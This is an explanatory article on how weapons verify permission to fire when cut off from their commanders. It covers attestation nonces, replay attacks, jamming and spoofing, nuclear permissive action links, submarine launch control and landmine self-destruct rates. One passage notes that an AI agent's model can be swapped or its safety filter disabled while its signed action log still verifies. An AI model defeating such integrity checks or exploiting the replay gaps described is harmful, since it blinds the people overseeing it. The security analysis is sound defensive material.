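# Attestation and authorization checks for weapons that operate disconnected or under jamming

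## How a weapon checks permission, and what jamming takes away

An authorization check is a test that a weapon must pass before it can arm, launch or engage. It is meant to show that an entitled person, the approver, has consented to the act. The test can be as simple as a code typed into a keypad or as complex as a cryptographic exchange with a remote headquarters. In a related technique, attestation, the weapon signs a report of the programs it is running, and a distant party, the verifier, uses the report to judge whether anyone has altered them. Both techniques come from ordinary computer security, and much of the literature on them concerns office networks, cloud servers and household devices.

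The strongest forms of attestation and authorization depend on a live exchange of messages, and armed forces want autonomous weapons in large part for places where one may be impossible. Kelsey Atherton, a reporter for the defence outlet C4ISRNET, explained in 2018 that American drone campaigns had worked because the skies held no hostile aircraft and the radio spectrum was free of interference. Neither condition was sure to last, so militaries were designing machines that could carry on out of contact. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, told developers in one programme to count on no more than 50 kilobits per second back to a human commander. That rate is poor for video but ample for a permission check, because a 32-byte random number and a 64-byte signature total 768 bits, which take about 15 milliseconds to send. The check therefore still works on a slow link, though the approver sees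 less of the target. It fails in a blackout, a period in which the weapon cannot exchange messages with its approver or verifier, whatever the cause.

### Sender, permission and software

When an armed drone receives the order "engage", authentication establishes that the order came from the sender it names. Authorization separately determines whether that sender may order this act. A genuine message from a supply officer, for example, should pass authentication but fail authorization. *Authorization*, a reference page from the engineers' association IEEE, notes that a user with a proven identity may still be refused.

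A signature on a message shows which key signed it, but not the condition of the machine that held the key. Attestation checks that condition. Sokolov (2026), in *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, gives the example of AI agents that keep signed logs of their own actions. If someone swaps an agent's model for a cheaper one or disables a safety filter, the log is still well formed and correctly signed, but it is wrong.

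Sound software also does not amount to permission. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the example of a company that may want to admit only the healthy laptops it owns to its network, rather than every healthy laptop from a given manufacturer. Similarly, a stolen drone may have untouched software, but the thief does not have permission to use it. RFC 9334 is an informational document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's protocols, and it names the roles in any attestation.

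### One attestation, step by step

Attestation has three roles. The attester reports on itself, the verifier appraises the report, and the relying party acts on the verdict. For example, the attester could be a drone, the verifier a maintenance centre at home, and the relying party a command post that sends release codes only to drones with a favourable verdict.

1. The verifier generates a random number, which engineers call a nonce, and sends it to the drone.
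2. The drone measures its software. To measure a program is to run it through a hash function, which reduces any input to a short value of fixed length; in practice no two inputs give the same value. Each layer measures the next before starting it: permanent code in read-only memory measures the program that loads the operating system, and that program measures the operating system. A protected chip accumulates the results in a register by the rule *new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)*, where H is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by". The final value therefore depends on every program measured and on their order.
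3. The chip signs the register's value and the random number together, with a key that never leaves the chip.
4. The verifier checks the signature, checks that the number is the one it sent, and compares the register's value with a reference value, the known result for unaltered software, which typically comes from the manufacturer.
5. The verifier signs its verdict and passes it to the command post, which sends the release code or withholds it.

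Under RFC 9334, the relying party treats a device as non-compliant until an authentic, satisfactory result arrives. The document lists three ways the process can fail in one common arrangement: the verifier rejects the device's report, the relying party rejects the verifier's result, or the verifier is unreachable.

Without the random number, the rest of the attestation is worth little, because an adversary can reuse an old report. *Remote Attestation* (Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm, 2020) describes an attack in which the adversary obtains a report from a device before infecting it, then answers the next request with the stored report. The signature is genuine and the measurements match the reference value, so only the missing or outdated number reveals that the report is old.

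Sokolov found this gap in working software. He tested Project Veraison, an open-source verifier that follows RFC 9334, with reports from a software imitation of the protected chip. The verifier rejected a report when he altered one of the measured items, because the register no longer matched the reference value, and when he flipped a single byte of the signed data, because the signature failed. But it accepted an old, valid report that he replayed. The software issued a fresh number for each session and repeated it in the verdict, but the module that judged the report never compared that number with the one in the report. Sokolov read the source code and found the same omission in Veraison's other module for chips of this kind, while three modules for other hardware made the comparison. After a small repair, the verifier accepted a report in its own session and rejected the identical report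 in a later one.

Even a correct exchange doesn't prove that the software is still in the state the report describes. The random number shows that the signature is recent, but a drone may be signing measurements it took hours earlier, at start-up. The software can also change just after the drone sends the report. Birkholz and colleagues accept these limits and aim for evidence recent enough to satisfy the party relying on it.

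### A live key check

When a weapon requests permission to fire, it sends the challenge itself. The drone's software generates a random number and transmits it with a description of the proposed act, such as the target vehicle and its position. The approver reviews what the drone has sent and, if satisfied, uses a console to sign the number and the description together. The drone checks the signature against a key stored on board, confirms that the number and the description are the ones it sent, and releases the weapon. Each request uses a new number, so a recording of an old reply can't authorize a later request. Signing the description along with the number stops anyone from attaching an approval for one target to another.

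The *Glossary* in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's digital identity guidelines calls this a challenge-response protocol and says it establishes that the party answering possesses and controls the secret. It does not establish that the party is the right person, so the console must be guarded against an intruder, who could pass the check from the approver's desk.

A digital signature uses two mathematically related keys. The signer computes the signature from the message with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the message was signed with that private key and has not changed since. NIST notes that a signature alone does not protect against replay, because a copy of a signed message is as valid as the original. A certificate is a statement, signed by an authority the recipient already trusts, that a given public key belongs to a given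 person or device.

A credential is a piece of data, usually signed, that a weapon accepts as proof of permission. Its expiry is a time limit written into it, which the weapon compares with its clock. Revocation withdraws the permission before that limit. The issuer cannot erase copies already in circulation, so it publishes a notice, and each device that might accept the credential needs a link to receive the notice.

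### Jamming, spoofing and links that work one way

Jamming overwhelms a signal with interference so that messages do not arrive, while spoofing sends false messages that the receiver accepts as real. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) describes both for small civilian drones. Satellite navigation signals are so weak when they reach the ground that a modest transmitter can jam them over a wide area. A skilled spoofer first imitates the true signals and then gradually shifts them, so that the aircraft drifts off course without triggering an alarm.

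Cryptography lets a drone reject spoofed orders, where designers use it. Sharifi and colleagues report that MAVLink, a protocol widely used between drones and their ground stations, sends its messages in plain text, and that few operators have adopted the optional signatures in its second version. Cryptography does not protect against jamming, because it cannot recover an order that never arrived. Romaniak and Levus, in *Adaptive software architecture for managing autonomous robotic logistics in contested environments*, give the example of the drone maker DJI, whose radio link has strong encryption that keeps outsiders from reading commands and video, but a jammer can still block the link.

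A link can also fail in only one direction. A jammer close to the drone swamps its receiver, while the drone's own transmissions may still reach a station farther away. Or a commander may impose radio silence, so that the drone receives but does not transmit. A drone that can only receive cannot send an attestation report or issue a challenge. It can still receive broadcasts of the time, a list of withdrawn permissions, or a signed order whose serial number is higher than that of the last order accepted, which rules out simple replay. *Epoch Markers* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, defines a similar broadcast, in which a central "bell" sends out ticks and receivers use the latest tick to establish freshness without consulting their own clocks.

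Broadcasts are vulnerable to delay, which a two-way exchange can detect. In RFC 9334, Birkholz and colleagues warn that a receiver can be equipped to notice missing or out-of-order ticks, but that this does not stop an attacker who only delays them. An adversary can likewise hold back a signed order and release it two hours later, and it will still arrive with a valid signature and a serial number the drone has never seen. In a two-way exchange, the party that sent the challenge times the reply and can reject one that takes too long.

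### What a blackout removes

Jamming immediately stops the exchange of fresh challenges. The drone cannot receive the verifier's random number or send its own to the approver, so neither the attestation nor the live key check can finish. It can still measure itself and store the results, but nobody else can verify them until contact returns.

Jamming also blocks revocation notices, and the drone has no way to distinguish a notice that was blocked from one that was never issued. By default, the last permission it received stays in force.

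The least obvious thing jamming takes away is trusted time. Many systems set their clocks by navigation satellites. The *GPS Interference* briefing from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, describes those signals as weak, easy to overpower and unauthenticated, and says most devices accept them blindly. AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release* reports that the regulator's updated guide for pilots lists time shifts among the signs of interference. A weapon can carry its own clock, but clocks drift, and the holder, meaning whoever physically possesses and operates the weapon, has physical access to this one. Birkholz and colleagues add that in many devices the clock lies outside the protected part of the processor, so that part has no sound basis for relying on it. If the clock runs slow or someone turns it back, the weapon can accept an expired permission as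 valid.

### Three substitutes, and what happens when a check cannot finish

Offline authorization is any check that the weapon completes with what it carries. It takes three main forms, and real systems combine them.

The simplest check compares a code that somebody enters with a secret value stored on the weapon, which unlocks if the two correspond. The approver keeps control by withholding the code, and can send it by voice or in a sealed envelope when there is no data link. The method needs no clock, but nobody can take back a code once the holder has it. The holder also has physical access to everything the weapon uses to check the code. Sharifi and colleagues describe capture attacks, in which an adversary seizes a drone to extract its keys or reprogram it. One countermeasure they describe derives keys from tiny physical irregularities in each chip so that nobody can copy them to another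 device. Banks and colleagues observe that attestation research generally assumes there are no such physical attackers, on the ground that defending against them is infeasible in most settings. That is a large assumption to make about a weapon that an enemy may capture.

A time-limited credential permits use until a stated time, then expires unless the approver renews it. To withdraw permission, the approver stops renewing the credential and lets it expire instead of revoking it. How long this takes depends on the credential's lifetime, and it works only if the clock is accurate.

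With a pre-loaded approval, a person approves a stated target, target type, area or period before launch, and the weapon applies those terms without further contact. This is the only one of the three that limits what the weapon may attack as well as whether it may attack. It also relies most on the weapon's own systems. Enforcing a limit on area requires an accurate position estimate, which spoofing can corrupt, and enforcing a limit on target type requires reliable recognition software.

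Each design also needs a rule for when a check cannot be completed. A weapon can fail closed, meaning it refuses to act, or fail open, meaning it continues to act. Most attestation protocols fail closed because they treat a device that does not answer as compromised. Banks and colleagues object that this is unsuitable for a hospital or a nuclear reactor, where equipment has to keep running. When small drones lose their link, they hover, return home or land, depending on how their autopilots are configured. The supply robots that Romaniak and Levus simulated switched to a planned route or a safe stop. The rule can also differ between functions, so an armed drone could keep flying its route while its weapon stays locked.

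The choice is harder for the weapon itself. An enemy with a jammer can disable a weapon that fails closed, meaning it won't fire when it can't get approval. If the weapon instead fails open, it can fire without approval whenever it is jammed or its holder deliberately disconnects the antenna.

### Six hours without contact

In a hypothetical case, a patrol drone leaves at 06:00 to watch a valley for enemy radar vehicles. It loses contact at 08:00 and regains it at 14:00. At 10:00, friendly troops capture one of the radar vehicles and start driving it back to their lines. The approver withdraws permission to fire, but the message does not reach the drone.

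If the drone has only a live key check, the outcome depends entirely on the failure rule. If the check fails closed, the drone can't fire for six hours, even at the radars it was sent to find. If it fails open, the drone can fire at any target for all six hours, including the four after the withdrawal.

Now suppose the ground crew entered a release code before take-off, and the drone matched it against the secret on board and unlocked its weapon for the whole flight. The drone can fire until 14:00 despite losing contact, and the withdrawal has no effect during the blackout. If the crew had not entered the code, the weapon would have stayed locked all day, because nobody can type a code into an aircraft in flight.

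A three-hour credential last renewed at 08:00 expires at 11:00, so the drone can still fire for an hour after permission is withdrawn at 10:00. If it fails closed, its weapon is then locked for three hours, until 14:00, which is a loss if the approver had wanted it to continue. A one-hour credential would have expired at 09:00, before the capture, and locked the weapon for five hours. If a false time signal had set the drone's clock back an hour, the three-hour credential would have lasted until 12:00.

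A pre-loaded approval for radar vehicles inside the valley until 13:00 prevents the drone from attacking a supply truck, or a radar on the far side of the ridge. But for three hours after the withdrawal, the drone can still attack the captured radar, which has friendly troops aboard, because the vehicle is of the approved type and inside the approved area, and the approved period has not ended.

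## Nuclear weapons: code locks on bombs, and submarines that can launch without them

Nuclear weapons have the longest record of checks that work without a communications link. Since the 1960s the United States has fitted many of its bombs and warheads with a permissive action link (PAL), a lock that keeps the weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. Its missile submarines had no such lock for more than thirty years, and their crews could physically launch with what they had on board, as British crews still can.

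### American bombs on allied aircraft

During the Cold War the United States kept nuclear weapons in Europe for allied air forces to deliver. American troops had custody of the bombs, but at times the bombs were loaded on aircraft ready for take-off with allied crews. In a letter to a submariners' journal, the Naval Submarine League's *On Crimson Tide*, the retired American admiral W. J. Holland writes that the aircrew needed a code number to release and arm the bomb. An American unit on the base gave them the number, which it received only after higher authority had approved use. Holland pictures a young captain beside the runway holding up a blackboard with the digits on it. The arrangement also addressed worries among the allies, such as Turkish concern about arming Greek aircraft.

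Holland dates these devices to the 1950s, which is probably too early. On 6 June 1962, President Kennedy committed the government to buying them in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (NSAM 160). His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had told him a week earlier that the hardware was of development quality and that production could begin soon. Kennedy chose the widest of five options, which covered every nuclear weapon dispersed to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held it. In a cost table in the White House papers, Wiesner estimated that this option would cost about $23 million and that installation would be complete by August 1964.

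Wiesner listed four aims for the lock, each technically harder than the last: to stop a single deranged individual, to satisfy the legal and political requirement of American control, to stop American or allied troops from using the weapons without authority in a crisis or battle, and to make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it. He thought existing measures partly met the first aim. The fourth could not be met until engineers could build a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock.

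Wiesner made two observations that apply to weapons that lose contact. Headquarters can send the number wherever it can send the order to fire, so the lock needs no extra link. Headquarters can also give the number to any level of command, down to the American custodian standing next to the weapon. Wiesner said this to reassure anyone who feared delay, but he acknowledged that it would return control to what it was before the lock.

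### What the lock does

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a safety manual, defines a permissive action link (PAL) as a device that requires coded inputs before the weapon's prearming circuits will work. Its stated purpose is to "delay" deliberate unauthorized acts. The chapter also describes a command that disables critical parts of the warhead, as well as sensors that may detect tampering and disable the same parts. Vipin Narang, a political scientist then at MIT, writes in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (2019) that modern PALs allow only a limited number of tries and that bypassing one is difficult but not impossible. He adds that nobody ever claimed PALs do more than delay unauthorized use.

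The limit on tries makes a short code usable. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, and someone who could test one every ten seconds would try them all in about 28 hours. If the weapon shut down after five wrong entries (an illustrative figure), that person's chance of success would be 1 in 2,000. With twelve digits, it would be 5 in a trillion. However, the limit also means that a nervous or careless crew can disable its own weapon.

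A PAL works offline. Unlike the live key check, it sends no challenge and waits for no reply. The code can reach the crew by radio broadcast, telephone or blackboard, even under radio silence. But the same code works until someone changes it, and it unlocks the weapon for any target. As a result, according to an article in War on the Rocks, the danger of an unauthorized launch grows after a first limited nuclear strike, because American safeguards concentrate on the time before the president authorizes use.

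The inner workings of PALs are secret. Public records show that early ones took four-digit codes and later ones six or twelve digits, that some accept several codes so that one message can unlock a chosen group of weapons, and that designers moved the lock from the weapon's outer circuitry to deep inside it. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist who studied the locks, has tried to infer the rest, though he calls the result guesswork. He believes the older locks were electromechanical switches and that the design relies heavily on a protective barrier that disables the weapon if breached. A 1961 memo he later obtained supports part of this. It describes a coded receiver, buried in the weapon, that interrupts the arming circuits. Bellovin also considers a design in which the code decrypts information the weapon needs in order to detonate. He thinks this would be the safest approach but has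 found no evidence that anyone built it.

The distinction matters for weapons that run on software. If a program only compares two numbers, anyone able to rewrite it can remove the comparison. Removing it doesn't help when the code is the key to encrypted instructions, because they remain unreadable without the key.

### Eight zeros

A lock of either design gives no protection against anyone who already knows the code. Bruce Blair, who had been a launch officer in the early 1970s for the Minuteman, the main American land-based missile, wrote in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004) that the Strategic Air Command, which ran the missile force, had installed locks on the Minuteman and then set them all to 00000000. He wrote that the launch checklist told crews to make sure no digit other than zero had been dialled in. According to Blair, the command worried more that the locks would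 delay a wartime launch than that someone would launch without orders. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who believed he had put the locks in place, said he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged" when Blair told him.

After the story spread in 2013, the House Armed Services Committee asked whether it was true, and the Air Force denied it. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) quotes the Air Force's answer, which *Foreign Policy* had seen, as saying that a "code consisting of eight zeros has never been used to enable" a Minuteman.

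Blair (2015) answered from Air Force manuals. According to the Minuteman manual in force in June 1973, the code switches were normally set to 00000000. Its launch checklist has a step for turning the enable switch but none for entering a code. The March 1978 version adds a step for entering an unlock code. Blair also quotes the Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977 on the reason for the change. The command wanted a smaller crew force to save money, and it wanted to let one of the two officers sleep on shift to make the longer duty bearable. Because that would have left one person awake with the means to launch, the command removed the enable code from the launch centre and fitted a new panel that needed a code from the launch order.

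This evidence favours Blair. The denial may rest on a narrow reading in which eight zeros on a panel are a resting position and not a code. But the exact digits hardly matter, because according to the official history the launch centre had an "independent launch capability" until the command removed the code. Holland's letter gives a different account. He understood that the Air Force chose the locks for Minuteman because its two-person crews, smaller than the four-person crews of the earlier Titan missile, needed an input from outside. He heard this second-hand, some years later, and it fits Blair's documents well for the period after 1977 but not for the 1960s.

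### American submarines

The Navy kept its missiles free of such locks for longer. Two articles that the U.S. Naval Institute published side by side in 1988 disagree about what that meant. In the first, Kelley, an analyst at a defence contractor, quotes McNamara's explanation that submarines deep underwater are hard to reach, so contact might be lost and the authorizing code would then not arrive. Seawater blocks most radio. Very low frequencies penetrate about 30 feet, so the submarine has to trail an antenna near the surface. Extremely low frequencies go deeper but carry data so slowly that a three-letter signal takes around fifteen minutes. Kelley also quotes 1985 testimony in which Commodore Theodore Lewin, head of the Navy's strategic submarine division, confirmed to Congress that the machinery contained nothing that the president had to unlock.

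Holland rejected the premise in his reply. He argued that submarines listen continuously to many transmitters on many frequencies, and that the order begins to arrive aboard before it reaches the land-based launch centres. The submarine does not need to answer, and it stays silent because an answer would reveal its position.

If Holland was right about the links, McNamara's reason for leaving out the lock is much weaker. The Navy's rules already forbade a crew to fire without an order, and the order can include the code, as Wiesner had pointed out in 1962. A missing code would therefore prevent an ordered launch only in special cases, such as when the order gets through but the code is garbled, or when everyone who knew the code is dead. Other reasons for leaving out the lock mattered more. No foreign troops had custody of the submarines' missiles, an enemy was unlikely to capture one at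 sea, and the Navy trusted its crews.

That trust rested on a procedure that John Weinstein, who then worked for the Navy, described to the Naval Submarine League in the late 1980s. The captain, the executive officer and a two-person team each had to check a launch order separately, and the captain and executive officer then had to authorize the launch independently. Only a two-person team could reach the keys to the fire control system, only the captain could reach the keys to the launcher, and only the weapons officer controlled the firing key. The captain could halt the sequence at any point. The Navy also screened and monitored everyone involved. Weinstein was defending his employer, but Kelley, who was not, agreed that no captain could launch alone. Kelley argued that the crew could launch if they acted together.

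The Navy later gave way on this. A federal committee under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, examined the question for the Pentagon. NTI, an American organization that works to reduce nuclear risks, describes the declassified parts of the committee's report in *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026). The committee's technology group considered coded electronic locks for all nuclear weapons at sea. The Department of Defense's *Secretary of Defense Press Release* (1994) then recommended coded control devices on all American nuclear systems, including submarines, by 1997. NTI concludes that the submarine work was finished in 1996 or 1997. Since then, a crew has needed a message from outside the submarine to launch. Holland was unpersuaded and wrote in his letter that critics wrongly assumed mechanical locks were better than people.

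The same committee studied devices that would destroy a missile after launch. NTI lists the options, including "active enable" and "active destruct", and finds little public sign that the Pentagon adopted any of them. The names suggest that an "active enable" missile would need a signal in flight to stay live, so jamming would stop it, and that an "active destruct" missile would keep flying if jamming blocked the signal to destroy it.

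### The Prime Minister's message and the Prime Minister's letter

Britain relies on four submarines, with one always at sea. The fullest public account of how it controls them is *United Kingdom* (Gower, 2019). John Gower, a retired rear admiral, commanded two submarines and was closely involved in British nuclear command policy and operations from 2008 to 2014. He discusses only what the government has made public.

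Only the British Prime Minister, or a deputy the Prime Minister has named in case of death, can order a launch. The order is a firing message that gives the targets, the date and time of launch, and any other constraints. The Prime Minister authenticates it, and from then on two operators handle it together at every stage. It goes out by several routes, at least one of which can survive a nuclear attack on the country. Aboard the submarine, two officers other than the captain authenticate the message and decode it with two separate sets of cryptographic material that match the sets used in London.

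This check works in only one direction. The submarine stays silent, and Gower writes that requiring it to reply would be unacceptable in the command system, so the government in London doesn't learn whether a message has arrived. Officials would advise a Prime Minister who had any doubt to delay the firing message until the last safe moment, because a cancellation might not arrive in time. Nobody can redirect or destroy the missile after launch.

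In 1995 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the Trident missiles that Britain was then acquiring from the United States would have coded control devices, and the government declined to discuss such arrangements in detail (Hansard, 1995). Gower states that the British system also has no PALs, or coded physical locks. He explains that Britain is a small country, so an overwhelming strike could kill the Prime Minister and every deputy and wreck the transmitters. The government wants an enemy to believe that the submarine could still retaliate. A lock that needed a code from London would defeat this purpose, and a lock whose code was aboard would restrain the crew no more than the all-zero Minuteman codes did. Gower says one can deduce from this policy that each submarine sails with everything it needs to launch.

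After such a strike, the crew's orders come from a letter. Each new Prime Minister writes one by hand to the captain of each submarine, and nobody else knows what it contains. Business Insider reports that the letters are kept in a safe inside another safe, and quotes the naval historian Matthew Seligman on the possible instructions: do nothing, retaliate, place the submarine under an ally such as the United States, or use your own judgement. The captain may open the letter only after a long procedure to establish that the country has suffered a devastating strike. Forces News reports that one of the checks is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting, and that submarines reportedly went on alert briefly in 2004 when a power cut took the station off the air for fifteen minutes.

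The letter of last resort may be a pre-loaded approval, but it can also forbid a launch. It differs from the drone approvals of the previous section, and from those in missiles and drones already in service, in what silence leads to. Under a time-limited credential, continued silence is a reason to stop, but in the British system it is part of the evidence that brings a dormant instruction into force. A false blackout is therefore dangerous in a way that it is not for a weapon that simply locks. The safeguard is the captain's procedure, which is slow, draws on several kinds of evidence and ends in a human decision. The submarine has time for this because it is hidden, and in peacetime its missiles are untargeted and at several days' notice to fire.

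### Always and never

These arrangements are different ways of settling one conflict, which Narang, crediting the political scientist Peter Feaver, calls the "always/never problem". A state wants its nuclear weapons to work every time it orders their use, and never at any other time. The Kirkpatrick committee's mandate included both demands. Measures that help meet one tend to make the other harder to meet. For example, a code held far away prevents a rogue launch but can also prevent an ordered one.

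Planners can try to measure the "always" side. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines an instruction from US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces. The command estimates the probability that crews will receive a valid order and carry out every step needed to commit a weapon. It doesn't combine this figure with its estimate of whether the weapon will then work, and Hayes objects that the overall probability is therefore unknown. If the two probabilities are independent, they can simply be multiplied. Suppose that crews receive and act on 95 orders in 100, and that weapons work 90 times in 100. An ordered strike would then succeed about 86 times in 100, and a code that failed once in fifty orders would reduce this to about 84. Planners can't estimate the "never" side from experience in this way, because there are no unauthorized nuclear launches to count.

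Narang argues that all nuclear states eventually delegate control of their weapons, and that the most important difference between them is when they do. He says the usual division of states into those that keep tight central control and those that delegate hides this difference. By delegation he means handing over the physical ability to use a weapon, regardless of who has formal authority to use it.

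| When the state gives up control | Narang's examples |
|---|---|
| In peacetime | US submarines in the Cold War; British submarines |
| Early in a crisis | Probably Pakistan and North Korea |
| In the middle of a war | South Africa's former arsenal, if at all |
| Very late, perhaps after a nuclear attack | China, as far as open sources show |

He presents several of these placements as hypotheses, since states hide such arrangements. A state may delegate early because it distrusts its communications. He mentions a rumour that North Korea once relied on its mobile phone network. An enemy would probably jam that network at the start of a crisis, so a leader who depended on it might reasonably hand over the ability to fire as soon as he ordered the weapons readied.

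Taken literally, the thesis is close to a truism, because a weapon that nobody at the launch point can ever fire is not a weapon. It is useful because it draws attention to when the power to launch is delegated. The American submarine locks of the 1990s delayed delegation from the day the submarine sailed to the moment an order arrived with a code. A state whose transmitters might not survive cannot delay it that long without giving up the "always". This probably explains why the Americans accepted the lock and the British did not. Weinstein could list airborne command posts, relay aircraft, ships and land stations that would all repeat the order, while Gower starts from a small country whose communications could be cut off by one attack.

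### Weapons with no crew to refuse

A cheap drone can check a code without outside contact, as a bomb with a permissive action link (PAL) does, but it lacks much of what made the nuclear systems tolerable.

The largest difference between these nuclear systems and a drone is the crew. On American submarines before 1997, preventing an unauthorized launch depended on several people having to agree and on any of several being able to refuse. On British submarines it still does. When the Air Force wanted to let one of the two Minuteman officers sleep, it had to use a real code to replace the second officer's check. A drone has nobody aboard, so its lock has to replace the whole crew, and it can do so only in part. A code can show that an approver released it, but it can't judge whether the order is mad or whether radio silence means a war or a power cut. The people who launch the drone can refuse,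 but only until it leaves.

The delay a PAL provides is also less useful for a drone than for a bomb. It helps when guards will notice a theft and troops will come to recover the weapon. Nobody searches for each small drone that fails to return, and an enemy who picks one up can work on it for months. Wiesner's fourth aim, making a weapon useless to whoever seizes it, was the hardest to achieve in 1962, and drones are routinely seized.

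Submarines can also wait longer for a message than drones can. Holland answered doubts about submarine radio by arguing that hidden forces have no need to hurry, so commanders can resend a failed message an hour later. A drone with forty minutes of battery cannot wait that long. If its code does not arrive before the battery runs out, the flight is over, so commanders will be tempted to release the code before take-off.

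The more often a weapon is used, the more tempting it is to make its codes convenient. Headquarters can hold back nuclear codes year after year because it never expects to need them on an ordinary day. Units that fly armed drones every day would need codes every day, and it would be easier to keep the codes with the unit or set them all alike. The Strategic Air Command chose convenience even for weapons it never used in combat. Wiesner's plan left out the Davy Crockett, a small nuclear weapon, because its size and possible deployment near the front made a lock particularly difficult. Electronics are now small and cheap enough to fit in almost any munition, but it is still hard to keep thousands of separate codes away from the troops who hold the weapons.

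Engineers would have to drop the PAL's limit on wrong entries, which is sensible when guards control who can reach the keypad. If a weapon took its code by radio, an enemy could transmit wrong codes until the weapon shut itself down. A long cryptographic signature makes the limit unnecessary, since nobody can guess one and the weapon can discard bad messages without counting them.

"Never" is harder to achieve with more weapons. Suppose that each weapon has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of firing without authority, independently of the others. A force of 500 would have about a 0.5 per cent chance of at least one unauthorized firing in a year, while a force of a million drones would average ten. Each drone would do far less damage than a nuclear weapon, so a state might accept a rate for drones that it would not accept for warheads. But independence is a favourable assumption. If all the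 drones share one code or one piece of faulty software, a single failure can unlock them together, whereas a submarine launch requires two different officers to agree.

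## Permissions that expire: landmines and friend-or-foe codes

The code for a permissive action link does not expire. Commanders who release a drone's code before take-off will at least want the permission to expire on its own. Weapons with this kind of expiry are older than nuclear locks, and the first ones used neither codes nor electronics.

### Mines that must become harmless

A 1907 Hague convention covers naval mines that explode on contact. Article 1, in the text published by the US State Department, forbids laying unanchored mines unless they are designed to become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them. The hour begins when control ends, however long the mine has been in the water, so the rule limits what a weapon may do once no one controls it.

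According to a naval-law article, *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, the convention has never strictly applied in any war, and it does not cover modern mines that react to a ship without touching it. It has still influenced the customary law on sea mines.

*Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II, sets numerical limits for land mines. It is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its strictest limits apply to anti-personnel mines that aircraft, artillery, rockets or mortars scatter from a distance. No more than 10 per cent of the activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that makes it inoperable when an essential component, such as a battery, runs out for good. With both mechanisms, no more than one activated mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

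The protocol therefore allows 100 out of 1,000 such mines to remain live after the first month and one after the fourth. If the self-destruct mechanism only just meets the first limit, the back-up has to disable 99 of the remaining 100. The protocol sets no limit between the first and fourth months, so all 100 could stay live for most of those three months.

The protocol is less strict about other mines. Scattered anti-vehicle mines need a self-destruct or self-neutralization mechanism and a back-up only "to the extent feasible", and the protocol sets no failure rates for them. Troops may lay anti-personnel mines with no timer if they mark, fence and watch the area and clear it before they leave, so human guards take the place of the expiry date. But if enemy action drives an army out, the protocol excuses it from guarding and clearing the area, even though the mines left there have no timer.

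GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, reproduces an Army manual's account of how American scatterable mines time their self-destruction. Each mine needs two signals at launch, one usually physical, such as spin or acceleration, and one electronic. The electronic signal also starts the self-destruct timer. After a delay that lets it come to rest, the mine tests its circuits, and about one in 200 fails the test and destroys itself at once. The others stay active for a preset period, in most systems 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. They begin destroying themselves when 80 per cent of the period has passed, so the first four-hour mines go off after 3 hours and 12 minutes. If the timer fails, the battery should run down within 90 to 120 days.

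### Mines that outlived their timers

The Pentagon told GAO that only one mine in 10,000 fails to self-destruct. The Army manual put the figure at 2 to 5 per cent, at least 200 times as high. American forces reported using about 118,000 of these mines in the 1991 Gulf War, so at the Pentagon's rate about 12 should have failed. Conventional Munitions Systems, a contractor that cleared one of seven battlefield sectors in Kuwait, reported finding 1,977.

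The Department of Defense replied that the contractor had misidentified ordnance. Its best example was an artillery-fired anti-tank mine, of which the contractor listed 746 duds although American forces had fired only 432. That is a fair objection to the 746, but excluding all of them still leaves 1,231 duds, about a hundred times the number expected for the entire war at the Pentagon's claimed rate. The Pentagon offered no figures of its own. Its manager for mine programmes had visited the clearance operation at the time and thought the contractor's records thorough and accurate.

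A better reason for caution is that "dud" covers two different faults: some mines never arm, and others arm but remain live after their timers run out. In a later test of the Army's Volcano system, which scatters mines from trucks and helicopters, 66 of 564 mines failed in some way, including 24 that had not armed and only one dud that could still explode. Nobody knows how many of the Kuwaiti duds had each fault. The contractor's staff treated them all as hazardous, and some described mines, which they took to be air-dropped Gators, exploding with no apparent trigger more than a year after the war.

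The Pentagon bases its reassurance mainly on tests of almost 67,000 mines at a proving ground, which left no live mines behind. At the usual 95 per cent confidence, that result is compatible with a true failure rate as high as one in 22,000. Officials quoted in The Washington Times (2020) put the chance of an anti-personnel mine staying active past its set period at 6 in a million, or about one in 167,000, but the tests were too small to establish that figure. According to Army field manuals, self-destruct mines are less reliable on sand, snow, hillsides and hard surfaces. An Army study from 2000 found dud rates above 7 per cent for one type with short timers and above 10 per cent with long ones.

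Disposal teams add a safety margin to a mine's timer. The longest setting on Gator mines is 15 days, but teams wait 22 days, about half as long again, and then normally blow up the duds from a distance.

### American policy since December 2025

The US Department of War (2025) issued an interim landmine policy on 2 December 2025. It allows American forces to use only mines that destroy themselves within 30 days and have a back-up that deactivates them. The policy is stricter than the treaty in one respect, because it covers every mine, including anti-vehicle and hand-laid mines. In other respects it is looser than the previous policy. The Washington Post's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*, published in the Daily Herald, reports that the Biden administration had prohibited anti-personnel mines everywhere except the Korean Peninsula. The new policy has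 no geographic limit, and regional commanders can approve use in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances, informing the secretary afterwards.

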